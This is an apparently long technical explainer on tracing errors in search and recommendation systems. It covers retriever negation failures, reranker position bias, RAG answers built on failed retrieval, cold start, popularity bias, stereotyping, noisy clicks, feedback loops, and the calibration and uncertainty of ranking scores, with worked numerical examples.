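A search for "Lisbon hotels without a casino" can return hotels with casinos. Pages about those hotels share the query's subject and most of its words, so their embeddings can be very close to the query's.

*NevIR* (2023) introduced a benchmark for this problem, made up of pairs of documents that are almost identical except for a negation. Each document has its own query, and a retriever passes a pair only if it prefers the right document for both queries, so random guessing would pass a quarter of the pairs. Cross-encoders did slightly better than guessing. Every other type of retriever did worse, including single-vector models, multi-vector models and those that match words. A retriever that ignores the negation tends to prefer the same document for both queries, so it gets one right and fails the pair.

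van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated these tests with newer models and added ExcluIR, a benchmark of queries that exclude something. Only cross-encoders and language models that rerank a whole list did reasonably well on both. Newer rankers have therefore reduced the failure, but they can't help if all 100 candidates are casino hotels.

This is a systematic model error, since the query contains all the information the engine needs. Training on more ordinary search logs would help little if few of the queries in them exclude anything. In *NevIR*, training on examples that contain negation greatly improved the models, but they still performed worse than humans.

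### Short, early and literal matches

Embedding models can also rank a page that merely mentions the subject of a query above one that answers it. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* with 250 factual queries. They used sentences from Wikipedia articles to assemble pairs of documents that differed in one feature, such as where the answer appeared.

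The models gave a document a lower score when the answer came later in it or when other text surrounded the answer. Exact matches between names raised the score, so "US" matched with "US" scored higher than "US" matched with "United States". Repeating the name of the thing being asked about also raised the score. The researchers reported how consistently each change moved the scores, which doesn't show how many places a page would lose in a real search.

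Combining these features made the models fail on more than 90 percent of the test pairs. In one pair, the question was who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One document gave the game's name twice and then mentioned its mixed reviews, while the other named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of text about a Nigerian town. Across the 250 pairs, six older single-vector models ranked the document with the answer higher in 0.4 to 2.4 percent of cases. The multi-vector model ColBERTv2 did so in 7.6 percent, and ReasonIR-8B, a newer and much larger single-vector model, in 8.0 percent. The researchers designed these pairs to cause failure, and few web pages put an answer in unrelated text, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary searches fail. They suggest, however, that newer retrievers have reduced the problem only slightly.

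Training has helped more with ranking a passage that contains the answer above one that doesn't when their other features are equal. Contriever, a model trained without labeled search queries, tended to score a passage lower when it contained the answer, while the supervised model Dragon+ scored it clearly higher.

All these preferences are systematic model errors. The answer is in the document, but unrelated text dilutes it when the encoder compresses the whole document into one vector. More training data of the same kind may make the errors worse. Fayyaz and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on a standard collection of search questions strengthened the preference for early text. An investigator can check a document by moving the answer to the top of a copy and running retrieval again. If the copy ranks much higher than the original, the answer's position was at least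 part of the cause.

### Rankers that follow the order of their input

Even when a search system retrieves the document a user wants, reranking can place it too low because of its position in the list of candidates. Engineers increasingly rerank with language models, which take a query and a whole list of candidates and sort the candidates by relevance. Their original order should not affect the result.

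*ResRank* (2026) describes such a ranker and tests it on BEIR, a group of retrieval benchmarks. The ranker did best when the candidates were in BM25's order, and reversing that order lowered its average score by more than six points. In most language models, each part of the input can draw on earlier parts but not later ones, so a candidate's position affects how the model processes it.

*ResRank* also notes that the problem is milder in practice because retrieval usually puts the more relevant documents first. This limits the effect on the average score, but it means the ranker is least reliable when the retrieval order is wrong, which is when reranking is most needed.

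Two experiments on recommendations measured the effect more directly. *Ranked by Position* (2026) reports moving a single film through every position in the input while leaving everything else unchanged. For films labeled as not relevant, the average output rank varied by 3.09 places with an ordinary language-model ranker and by 0.06 places with one designed to ignore input order. The ordinary ranker favored positions a little before the middle over the first and last, so putting an item first would not have given it the best rank.

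Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found that input order can also reverse a model's preference between two items. They showed that giving every input position similar exposure on average does not remove these reversals.

The error is systematic because the model favors the same input positions each time. Repeated runs on an unchanged list can therefore agree and still be wrong. Shuffling the candidates before each run exposes the problem, since the rank of the wanted document will then vary. Engineers can combine the rankings from several shuffled runs, which takes more computation, or train the model on shuffled lists. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) describes both approaches and proposes a training method that also corrects for where relevant documents usually appear.

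### Generated answers that hide a failed retrieval

Many search products now use a language model to write an answer from retrieved passages. An answer based on irrelevant passages can read as fluently as a good one, so a searcher may miss a retrieval failure that would be obvious from a page of irrelevant links.

*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models received only the top passage for each question. When that passage lacked the fact needed to answer, the models often filled the gap from memory. For one combination of model and dataset, 71 of 100 answers contained claims that the passage did not support. For another, 93 of 100 did. These rates may be unusually high, because the study singled out both combinations because their uncertainty scores behaved oddly. An unsupported claim can be true, since the model may have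 learned the fact in training.

Products differ greatly in what they do when retrieval fails. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares CustomGPT.ai with Google's Gemini and its File Search tool on 3,000 questions. Gemini declined to answer four times. On questions that the documents could answer, CustomGPT.ai declined 289 times over the whole study, and in 258 of those cases, its retrieval had returned no citations. When answers had been deliberately left out of the documents, systems answered from memory between 0 and 98 percent of the time, depending on their policy.

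Both products gave wrong answers to only about 2 percent of the ordinary questions, but checking for sources would not have caught most errors. CustomGPT.ai cited sources in 98 percent of its wrong answers. Gemini retrieved passages for practically every question, including all those it got wrong, so their presence could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A passage can be on the right topic but lack the fact needed to answer the question. *SoK* (2026), a review of these systems, gives this as one reason why legal research tools with retrieval made false or unsupported claims in up to 33 percent of cases in earlier research.

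To trace a wrong answer, an investigator needs to know what the language model received. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an insurance officer whose assistant wrongly reports that a policy covers damage from a burst water heater. The clause excluding such damage may never have reached the model, or the model may have received it and contradicted it. The book proposes checking *context recall*, whether the retrieved passages contain what the answer needed, and then *faithfulness*, whether those passages support the answer. Low context recall means retrieval failed, even if the answer is faithful. If context recall is adequate but faithfulness is low, the model failed. If both are adequate, a person should check whether the answer was really wrong.

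In a simulation with 600 wrong answers whose causes were known, this rule attributed 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation, and left 34 undetermined. It matched the known cause 91 percent of the time. Real cases are likely to be harder, because someone first has to decide which passages the answer needed.

When retrieval is at fault, the investigator can treat the missing clause as the wanted document and go through the four questions again. The language model lacked information, but if the system answers whenever a passage is missing, that is also a systematic error. Contradicting a clause the model did receive is a different mistake, and *Understanding and Debugging Failures in N-Gram-Based Generative Retrieval* (2026) lists possible reasons for it, including memory that overrides the retrieved text and a tendency to overlook passages in the middle of a long input.

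Giving the model the right passage by hand and asking again helps separate the two faults. In one such experiment, Fayyaz and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 93.6 percent of questions correctly when given the document containing the answer. When given the document that retrievers preferred, it was slightly less accurate than with no document.

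## Tracing an unwanted recommendation to its cause

A recommender usually has no query, so it has to infer what a person wants from what they did before. Most recommenders rely on *collaborative filtering*, which uses the choices of many people to predict those of one. The system may recommend what users with similar histories liked, or items that appeal to the same people as the items the user already chose. If someone can name the item the user would have preferred, an investigator can trace it through the index, retrieval and ranking, as in search. Often nobody can, so the investigator has to start from the unwanted item and find out why the system showed it.

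### New users and new items

Collaborative filtering has almost no data on new users or new items, a problem engineers call *cold start*. Karzand and Bresler (2025), in *Optimal Sequential Recommendations*, analysed it with a mathematical model in which users and items each fall into a limited number of types. A table records whether each user type likes or dislikes each item type. The system starts without information about the types or the table. At every step, it recommends one new item to each user and receives only the user's like or dislike in return.

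Karzand and Bresler call a recommendation bad when the system has too little evidence to expect that the user will like it. Their model has four such cases, shown here with invented examples.

| What the system doesn't know | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The user's type and the item's type | A new subscriber sees a film released today | Ratings by the subscriber and ratings of the film |
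| The item's type | A long-time subscriber sees a film released today, which nobody of the same type has rated | Ratings of the film |
| The user's type | A new subscriber sees a famous thriller before rating any thriller | Ratings by the subscriber |
| How this user type feels about this item type | An opera lover sees a horror film, and no opera lover has rated one | One opera lover's rating of any horror film |

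A user may still like a recommendation that is bad in this sense. The proofs show that, for typical preference tables, the user dislikes it with probability at least one half in the last case and at least one third in the others.

The system can usually classify items before it can classify users, because many people can rate the same item in one step, while each person rates only one item per step. Two steps can be enough to show that two items are similar. Distinguishing 1,000 types of user takes on the order of ten ratings from each person, since ten yes-or-no answers have about 1,000 possible combinations. The model leaves out descriptions of users and items and assumes that ratings contain no mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide to real services.

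Recent experiments show that collaborative filtering does badly on new items. *Keeping the Index Open* (2026) removed every interaction with 742 of 3,706 items from the training data, then had models rank those 742 for each user. A collaborative model put 3.1 percent of the wanted items in its top 20, compared with 2.7 percent for random guessing. *DREAM* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports that four newer recommenders found almost none of the wanted new items on three datasets. The paper attributes this failure to the short code these models give each item before any user has responded to it.

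Descriptions can partly make up for missing behaviour. However, *SocRipple* (Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, 2025), which describes a video recommender at Meta, notes that methods based only on content capture too little about what suits a particular user. A model may also make poor use of the descriptions it has. *Warmer for Less* (Ebrahimi, Gudmundsson and Jiang, 2025) found that Pinterest's models often treated descriptions as less important than past engagement and gave new items lower scores. Changing the models raised engagement with fresh content by 10 percent without reducing overall engagement, which suggests that part of what looked like missing information was systematic model error.

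A new item can also reach the wrong people first. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) argues that choosing the best items for each user can give a new video a poor initial audience, and proposes choosing the best users for each item instead. If the first viewers skip the video, the system may treat it as unappealing even though other people would have enjoyed it.

Recommendation systems often use the behaviour of a group in place of the history a new user lacks. *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (2026) describes a service that assigns the tastes of a demographic group to newly activated devices, which improved several engagement measures in a live test. The group's tastes are a reasonable first guess, but they become a source of systematic error if the system keeps relying on them after the user's own choices have contradicted them.

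### Popularity bias

Popular items are another safe guess when a system knows little about a user. *Popularity bias* is the tendency to recommend them too much, but researchers disagree about what counts as too much. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the overall popularity of recommended items, the concentration of recommendations on a few items, and the difference in popularity between a user's history and their recommendations. The last of these matters most for an individual complaint, because someone who mostly listens to hits has no obvious reason to complain about getting more of them.

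A common measure of this difference is popularity lift. Let *H* be the average popularity of the items in a user's history and *R* the average popularity of their recommendations:

popularity lift = (R − H) / H

If songs in the listening history average 200 plays and recommended songs average 300, the lift is 0.5. One huge hit can distort either average. The measure can also miss a problem, because a listener who likes both hits and obscure songs may get only moderately popular ones and still have a lift of zero.

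Schirmer and colleagues instead compare the whole popularity distributions of the user's history and the recommendations. In the simplest version of their check, an investigator finds the median popularity of the recommendations and calculates what share of the user's history falls below it, which should be about half. If 80 percent of the history is less popular than the median recommendation, the system is recommending items that are too popular for this user.

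The study tested SASRec, a widely used model that predicts a person's next choice from the sequence of earlier ones. On two film datasets and one of beer ratings, it tended to recommend items less popular than those in users' histories, contrary to the usual complaint that recommenders favor popular items. On a dataset of places visited in Tokyo, the popularity of the recommended items closely matched that of the items in users' histories. Methods that reduce the popularity of recommended items for everyone worsened the mismatch. The study covers only one basic model, but it shows why an investigator should measure the direction of the bias before anyone corrects it.

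*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), a case study of a news site, also found that personalized lists contained less popular articles than the control group saw. Article popularity was highest in the lists shown to the least active readers. The system may have recommended popular stories because it had little data about these readers, though people who visit rarely may also prefer the main news.

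### Giving a user the tastes of a group

A recommender can learn the average taste correctly and still pull individual users' recommendations too far towards it. Ahn and Lin (2023), in *Break Out of a Pigeonhole*, call this *stereotyping*. They distinguish it from *system-level bias*, a difference between what users choose on average and what the system recommends on average. Both can cause *miscalibration*, here meaning that the mix of genres in a user's recommendations doesn't match the mix in their history. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey, quotes a well-known example from 2018 in which someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should get recommendations in roughly the same proportion.

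Suppose instead that this person's list is only 45 percent romance. The averages for all users, also invented, help explain why.

| | Romance | Action |
|---|---|---|
| This user's history | 70% | 30% |
| This user's recommendations | 45% | 55% |
| Average history | 40% | 60% |
| Average recommendations | 35% | 65% |

The user gets 25 percentage points too little romance. Five of those points are system-level bias, because the average user also gets five points too little. The other 20 are stereotyping, because the user's history contains 30 points more romance than the average history, but their recommendations contain only 10 points more than the average recommendations.

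Ahn and Lin use a measure that also works with many genres, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. If *p* is the share of each genre in the history and *q* its share in the recommendations, miscalibration is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all genres:

0.70 ln(0.70/0.45) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.55) ≈ 0.13

The same calculation on the two averages gives a system-level bias of about 0.005. To score stereotyping, Ahn and Lin measure how far the user's history is from the average history, then subtract the distance between the user's recommendations and the average recommendations. Each distance is the mean of the divergences in both directions. The score here is about 0.17, and any positive score means the system has moved the user closer to the average.

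Unlike the percentage points, these scores don't add up to the total. The paper also splits each user's miscalibration into a "bias effect" and a "variance effect", but their sum leaves out the user's own distance from the average. In this example they add up to −0.06, although the miscalibration is 0.13, so they can't be used as shares of the total.

Ahn and Lin applied their measures to five algorithms, using data on 5,180 users of the film site MovieLens. The algorithms stereotyped people with unusual tastes most and gave people with narrow interests lists that were too varied. Recommendations for women and older users, both minorities in the data, were more miscalibrated on average. UserKNN, a simple method that recommends what similar users chose, stereotyped people most but had the lowest miscalibration of the five, so a low average can hide stereotyping.

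A mismatch is evidence of a fault only if the history reflects what the person wants. The person may have watched many of those films because the system recommended them, and after 70 romances they may want something different. Short lists also vary by chance. If a system picked 20 films at random in the right proportions, the number of romances would often be two or three above or below the expected 14, so an investigator should combine several lists.

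### Clicks that do not mean interest

The accidental tap on Instagram's Explore page is an example of a false positive, an action that a system wrongly counts as interest. *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback* (2025) also includes clicks on misleading headlines and clicks by people browsing a site aimlessly. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports that people now consciously change their behaviour to influence their feeds, so a click may show what they want to see later rather than interest in the item itself.

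Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, surveyed users about such experiences. They define *hesitation* as uncertainty that takes extra effort to resolve before a person decides whether an item interests them. In *tolerance*, a person starts out curious and continues for a while after realizing that they don't want the item. The researchers ran two surveys through CSDN, a Chinese site for software developers. The first received 6,644 responses, of which 5,556 were valid, and the second received 3,864, of which 2,879 were valid.

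Of the respondents, 43 percent complained that incidental behaviour, such as clicking out of curiosity or on a trending topic, had seriously affected their recommendations and led to irrelevant items. Hesitation was reported by 94 percent, and 59 percent felt frustrated or that they had wasted their time when they explored an item at length and then lost interest. While 90 percent agreed that opening a product without buying or saving it implies a lack of real interest, 88 percent agreed that the same is true of skimming a video or watching much less of it than usual.

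These figures come from technically minded people who already knew about recommender systems, and some of the questions were leading. The 43 percent is the share of people who believe that incidental behaviour caused the problem. Incidental behaviour could actually cause a much lower or higher share of unwanted recommendations.

A live experiment provides some evidence that the effect is real. Zou and colleagues changed how a Chinese video service labeled its training data. If someone opened a video but watched a smaller part of it than they usually watched, the model no longer counted this as full interest. In four week-long tests with 80,000 users each, the share of users who returned the next day rose by an average of 0.15 to 0.67 percent. Results for single days ranged from a fall of 1.82 percent to a rise of 2.70 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The rule is also crude,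 because even someone who enjoys every video will watch a smaller part of some than their average.

### How a recommender narrows its own training data

Most services retrain their models on users' recent behaviour, which depends partly on what the previous model showed them. This *feedback loop* can turn a small chance error into a lasting one.

Suppose users would click on items A and B equally often, 10 percent of the time. The system shows each item 100 times, and by chance A gets 12 clicks and B gets 8. The model now ranks A higher, so the system shows only A for the next 1,000 visits, which produce about 100 more clicks. When engineers retrain the model, A has 112 clicks from 1,100 showings, or 10.2 percent, while B still has 8 from 100, or 8 percent. The estimate for A is now close to the true rate, but the estimate for B is still too low because the system has collected no new data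 on it. A model trained on raw click counts would do even worse, because A has 14 times as many clicks as B.

Variance caused the initial mistake. More data would normally remove the error, but the new data are all about A. Showing B occasionally would correct the estimate, which is why operators use this kind of exploration.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated the loop with 100 users whose true preferences stayed fixed. Each user chose one item per round, based on how much they expected to like it and how high the system had ranked it. The researchers compared four standard methods with random recommendations and with an ideal recommender based on what each user would enjoy. They trained the methods either once, after 50 rounds, or in every round after the first ten.

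The study measured narrowing by pairing each user with the most similar other user and calculating how much their chosen items overlapped. Similar people make some of the same choices even under ideal recommendations, so the study counted only the overlap beyond that level. When the recommenders were trained only once, this extra overlap rose slightly and then disappeared. With repeated training, all four standard methods made users' choices more alike than the ideal recommender did, without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility also tended to have more extra overlap with their most similar user, so average results could hide the harm to them.

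More recently, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, used the real purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm to simulate two years of behaviour with monthly retraining. They varied how often people followed the recommendations, from never to always, and measured how concentrated demand was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and approaches 1 when a few items get all the demand.

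On the Amazon data, most of the eight recommenders concentrated demand more when people followed their recommendations more often. The largest reported rise in concentration was from 0.71 to 0.95. On the Last.fm data, the changes were small, and much of the growth for top tracks came from existing listeners playing them again.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the loop makes each person's purchases more diverse. The 2026 paper revises this conclusion. Simulated users who followed recommendations more often had more varied consumption at the end of the simulation, especially on Last.fm, but everyone's consumption became less varied over time, even when nobody followed the recommendations. The simulated users mostly chose among popular items or items they had bought before, which could have narrowed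 their choices without any recommender. An investigator who sees a real user's choices narrowing therefore needs to compare that user with people who got fewer recommendations.

### Checking the logs for each cause

The logs need to record the data the system had when it made the recommendation. A film with 10,000 ratings today may have had three at the time. The logs also need to record which items the system showed each user, so that analysts can distinguish items the user ignored from items the system never showed. Chaney and colleagues advise operators to record information about the recommender in use alongside users' behaviour, so that analysts can later separate its influence from people's preferences.

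| Suspected cause | What to look for in the logs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New user or item | Few earlier interactions, and fewer unwanted results as histories grow | Compare users and items of different ages |
| Popularity bias | Far more or less than half of the user's history falls below the median popularity of their recommendations | Repeat the check on several lists |
| Stereotyping | The list stays close to the group average despite a long and unusual history | Remove demographic data and rerun the model |
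| Accidental or exploratory click | A new topic appears soon after one brief visit | Delete that visit and rerun the model |
| Feedback loop | An item's lead grows with each retraining, and most of its clicks come from recommendations | Retrain on choices that people made through search |

Training loss and repetition can also help identify misleading clicks. *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback* notes that misleading clicks tend to have a higher training loss, meaning the model predicts them less accurately. But a genuine new interest is also hard to predict, and people with unusual tastes may have many high-loss clicks. Repetition can help distinguish these real interests from misleading clicks. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) discusses methods that treat an interaction as more reliable when a person returns to the same item. Someone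 who plays a song 20 times probably likes it, although repetition won't help with products that people buy only once.

Deleting a suspicious click and rerunning the model is the most direct test, but it needs a control. If a new user has only three recorded clicks, removing any one of them may change the whole list. The investigator should therefore repeat the test with each of the other clicks, deleting them one at a time. If the unwanted items disappear only when the suspicious click is deleted, that click is probably the cause.

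## Estimating how sure a ranking model is

Once an investigator has traced a bad result to the ranker, the next step is to estimate how uncertain the model's prediction was. An item with a ranking score of 3.0 is placed above one with a score of 2.0, but neither number gives the chance of a click or the likely size of the model's error. Engineers get the chance of a click by calibrating the scores. To estimate the likely error, they vary the model slightly and measure how much the scores change.

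### Turning scores into probabilities

Many ranking models learn from pairs of items. Training pushes the score of the item the user chose above the score of the one the user passed over. If the two items have scores sᵢ and sⱼ, a common formula for the probability that the first should rank higher is

P(i above j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 100 to every score for a query would leave these probabilities and the order unchanged, so a 3.0 for one query can't be compared with a 3.0 for another. *MLPlatt* (2026) makes the same point about rankers in general. Tests of ranking quality don't reveal the problem. They depend only on the order of the items, not the scale of the scores, as *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) notes.

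Training a model to order items can improve its ranking but worsen its calibration. *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (2024) reports tests in which a model trained to predict each outcome separately was better calibrated than two models trained on pairs or whole lists. The other two ranked items better, but their scores were useless as probabilities.

Engineers can correct the scale after training. *Platt scaling* uses held-out data to fit two numbers, *a* and *b*, in the formula

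p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

With *a* = 1 and *b* = −4, scores of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5 become probabilities of 27, 12 and 8 percent. *Isotonic regression* fits a rising series of steps instead of a smooth curve.

As long as *a* is positive, Platt scaling leaves the order unchanged, so users see the same list. Calibration affects the list only when the system combines the probabilities with something else. In a weighted sum like the one Instagram's Explore page uses, overstating every click probability by half has the same effect as raising the weight on clicks by half. A systematic model error may therefore look like a badly chosen objective.

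### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Engineers sort predictions into bins by their predicted probability, compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency, and average the gaps. If bin *b* holds n_b of the *n* predictions, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average prediction in b − observed frequency in b|

The table works this out for 1,000 invented predictions.

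| Average prediction | Items shown | Clicks | Observed frequency | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.20 | 300 | 45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The ECE is only 0.035, even though the model predicts almost twice as many clicks for the top-scoring items as they receive, and users are most likely to see those items. A model that gave every item a 10 percent chance of a click would have an ECE of zero here, because 100 of the 1,000 items drew a click, but it could not rank the items.

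A ranker that is well calibrated on one set of queries may be poorly calibrated on another. Penha and Hauff (2021), in *On the Calibration and Uncertainty of Neural Learning to Rank Models*, tested this with rankers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. The rankers had to pick the right reply to a message from ten candidates, and the messages came from three collections of online conversations. When the test data resembled the training data, ECE was only 0.002 to 0.006. It was on average 4.6 times higher when the conversations came from a different collection, and 7.9 times higher when the researchers chose the wrong replies by a different method than in training.

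The highest of these errors was only 0.05, but the researchers measured them on equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant replies. Calibration worsened as they added irrelevant replies, which made the test more like real ranking. The changed proportions explain part of this decline. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of replies an 80 percent chance of being relevant, so the group has four relevant replies for each irrelevant one. If irrelevant replies become nine times as common and their scores stay about the same, the group will have four relevant replies for every nine irrelevant ones. The true chance of relevance is then about 31 percent, but the model still predicts 80 percent.

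### Calibrating an order

ECE requires a probability for each item, but many rankers only produce scores that are comparable within one query. One way to get probabilities is to divide the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials for all the candidates. Cohen, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Relevance Scores are Equal*, point out that the result depends on the number of candidates. If two documents score 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88 percent. Adding ten more documents that score 0 lowers its probability to 40 percent, although its score has not changed.

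Cohen and colleagues therefore measured calibration on pairs of documents from the same query, one relevant and one irrelevant. They compared the model's probability for its preferred order with how often that order was right. *DecisionRank* (2026) also measures calibration on pairs, applying ECE to documents with different relevance grades to compare current language-model rerankers.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) proved in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that a model with calibrated probabilities for complete rankings also has them for smaller groups of items and for the top few places. But a model can be calibrated for smaller groups, such as pairs, without being calibrated for the top places, and vice versa. Anyone investigating complaints about first results should therefore check the model's probabilities for first place.

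*EviRank* (2026) proposes a confidence score for rankings that is higher when the item the user wants is more likely to be near the top. It argues that confidence in a ranking shouldn't be a probability of being correct. Such a score can help compare lists, but a value of 0.7 doesn't mean that anything will be right 70 percent of the time.

Prompting a language model to state its confidence doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (2026), rerankers without special training for this task state high confidence for most queries, and their stated confidence is poorly calibrated.

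### What calibration can leave unchanged

A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated on average and still do little to help find its mistakes. In *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection*, Tae and Lee (2026) tested models that label search results, for example as relevant or irrelevant. They calibrated the models with several methods, including *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities. Dividing by a number above 1 lowers the model's confidence in every prediction.

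On one product-search dataset, the model's labels were right 57 percent of the time. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 0.183 to 0.013. Tae and Lee also measured how well low confidence identified the wrong labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order would score about 0.43. The score was 0.462 both before and after calibration. With only two possible labels, temperature scaling doesn't change how decisions rank by confidence, so it can't make the errors easier to find.

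Averaging can also hide differences between kinds of decision. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, each with 70 percent confidence. It labels 500 results relevant and the other 500 irrelevant, and is correct for 50 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second. Overall, 70 percent of its labels are correct, so its calibration looks perfect. But half the results that shoppers see labeled as relevant are irrelevant.

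Tae and Lee found such differences in all six of their datasets. Among predictions with similar confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy varied with the predicted label by an average of 6.6 to 60.8 percentage points. Fitting a separate curve for each label on the product-search data raised the error-detection score from 0.462 to 0.558 without changing the labels. On a dataset of scientific papers, where the labels differed least, the same method did not improve the score.

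The researchers mostly used simple models, which may have exaggerated the effect. But in a further test on web-search data, a stronger model with an ECE of only 0.014 also improved, from 0.631 to 0.730. An investigator should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of decision.

### Getting a variance from dropout or an ensemble

Even when a model's probability is calibrated, another version of the same model might have given a different one. An ensemble of separately trained copies shows how much the score might differ. If four copies give the same item scores of 2.3, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.7, the mean is 3.0. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.25, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.5.

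*Dropout* produces a similar spread from one model. During training, it switches off randomly chosen units in the network at each step, which keeps the network from relying too much on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off when the model makes predictions. If they leave it on and score the same item repeatedly, each run uses a slightly different network and the scores vary. Cohen and colleagues ran their rankers' final layers 150 times for each document but the rest of the network only once, so the method added little computation.

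Both methods improved calibration in the two 2021 studies, though not in every test. Penha and Hauff reported that averaging the scores lowered ECE by a mean of 14 percent with an ensemble and 10 percent with dropout across several combinations of training and test data, but in one combination an ensemble raised it by 25 percent. Cohen and colleagues summarized their improvement as about 30 percent. On one test collection, the pairwise error of a small BERT model fell by 34 percent, from 0.703 to 0.465, and a second BERT model did nearly as well. In the other four combinations of model and collection, the error fell by 13 to 20 percent in three and rose slightly in one.

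The spread of the scores can leave out the effect of the particular sample of logs used for training. Penha and Hauff trained every copy on the same data, so the copies disagreed only because of their random starting points and other chance events in training. To measure the effect of the sample as well, engineers would have to train each copy on a different sample of the logs. With dropout, the spread also depends on the share of units engineers choose to switch off.

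### From uncertain scores to an uncertain list

Whether a variance is large enough to matter depends on how far apart the scores are. *Are Recommenders Self-Aware?* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores and their variances into one measure for a whole list, called *list distribution uncertainty*, or LiDu.

They treat each item's score as a normal distribution with mean sᵢ and variance σᵢ². If the scores of two items vary independently, the difference between them is also normal, with mean sᵢ − sⱼ and variance σᵢ² + σⱼ². Item *i* outranks item *j* when this difference is positive, which has probability

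πᵢⱼ = Φ((sᵢ − sⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below a given value. LiDu multiplies these probabilities for every pair in the model's order and takes the negative logarithm:

LiDu = −ln(product of πᵢⱼ over all pairs with i above j)

A list whose order is certain has a LiDu of zero. The table shows the calculation for three items, A, B and C, with scores of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5.

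| | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that A outranks B | 0.921 | 0.681 |
| Probability that A outranks C | 0.983 | 0.760 |
| Probability that B outranks C | 0.760 | 0.593 |
| Product | 0.689 | 0.307 |
| LiDu | 0.37 | 1.18 |

Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they share items. If A outranks B and B outranks C, then A must outrank C. With this dependence included, the probability of the order A, B, C is about 0.68 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, so the uncertainties would be 0.38 and 1.09. The approximation is therefore good when the scores are well separated and worse when they overlap.

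The formula also ignores whether two scores rise and fall together. Li and colleagues apply dropout only to the user's embedding, so the scores of two similar items may move together from run to run. If item A scores above item B in every run, their order is certain, but LiDu still assigns some uncertainty to it. An investigator can avoid this problem by counting how often A outranks B across the runs.

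A good list can have a high LiDu. Two items with equal scores add 0.69 to LiDu however small their variances are, even if the user would love both. Li and colleagues found that LiDu tended to be higher for varied lists and for people with changeable tastes.

### How well list uncertainty tracks performance

Li and colleagues first tested LiDu on synthetic data, where they knew the right order. Its correlation with ranking accuracy was −0.227 in one test and −0.301 in a larger one. They expected a negative correlation, since more uncertain rankings should be less accurate, but these correlations are weak. Squaring them shows that LiDu accounted for only about 5 and 9 percent of the variation in accuracy. Adding up the variances of the items' scores instead gave almost no correlation with accuracy. LiDu's correlation grew stronger when the model had more training data.

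The researchers then tested five recommenders on six real datasets covering beauty products, groceries, films, books, jobs and local businesses. They held out the last item each user interacted with and measured how high the recommender ranked it. For these longer lists, they used a version of LiDu that gives less weight to lower positions and skips comparisons between close neighbours. They got the variances from dropout, an ensemble of five models, or a final layer trained to output a variance with each score.

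The table gives averages over all 30 combinations of dataset and recommender, with the sign of the correlation reversed so that higher is better. The last column shows how often the less uncertain of two lists was the better one, where guessing would be right half the time. It leaves out pairs with nearly equal uncertainty.

| Measure | Average correlation with performance | Better list identified |
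|---|---|---|
| LiDu, learned variance | 0.22 | 66.5% |
| LiDu, dropout | 0.20 | 65.4% |
| LiDu, ensemble | 0.17 | 63.5% |
| Spread of the top items' scores | 0.16 | 62.9% |
| Model's training loss for the user | 0.11 | 62.1% |

LiDu's advantage over the simpler measures is modest, and the results vary widely. On the job data, LiDu with a learned variance reached correlations of 0.71 and 0.76 for two recommenders. On the MovieLens film data, its correlations were between 0.03 and 0.19 across all three sources of variance, and the training loss did better for three of the five recommenders. For one recommender on the Yelp data, the correlation had the wrong sign when LiDu used dropout, meaning that more uncertain lists were slightly better.

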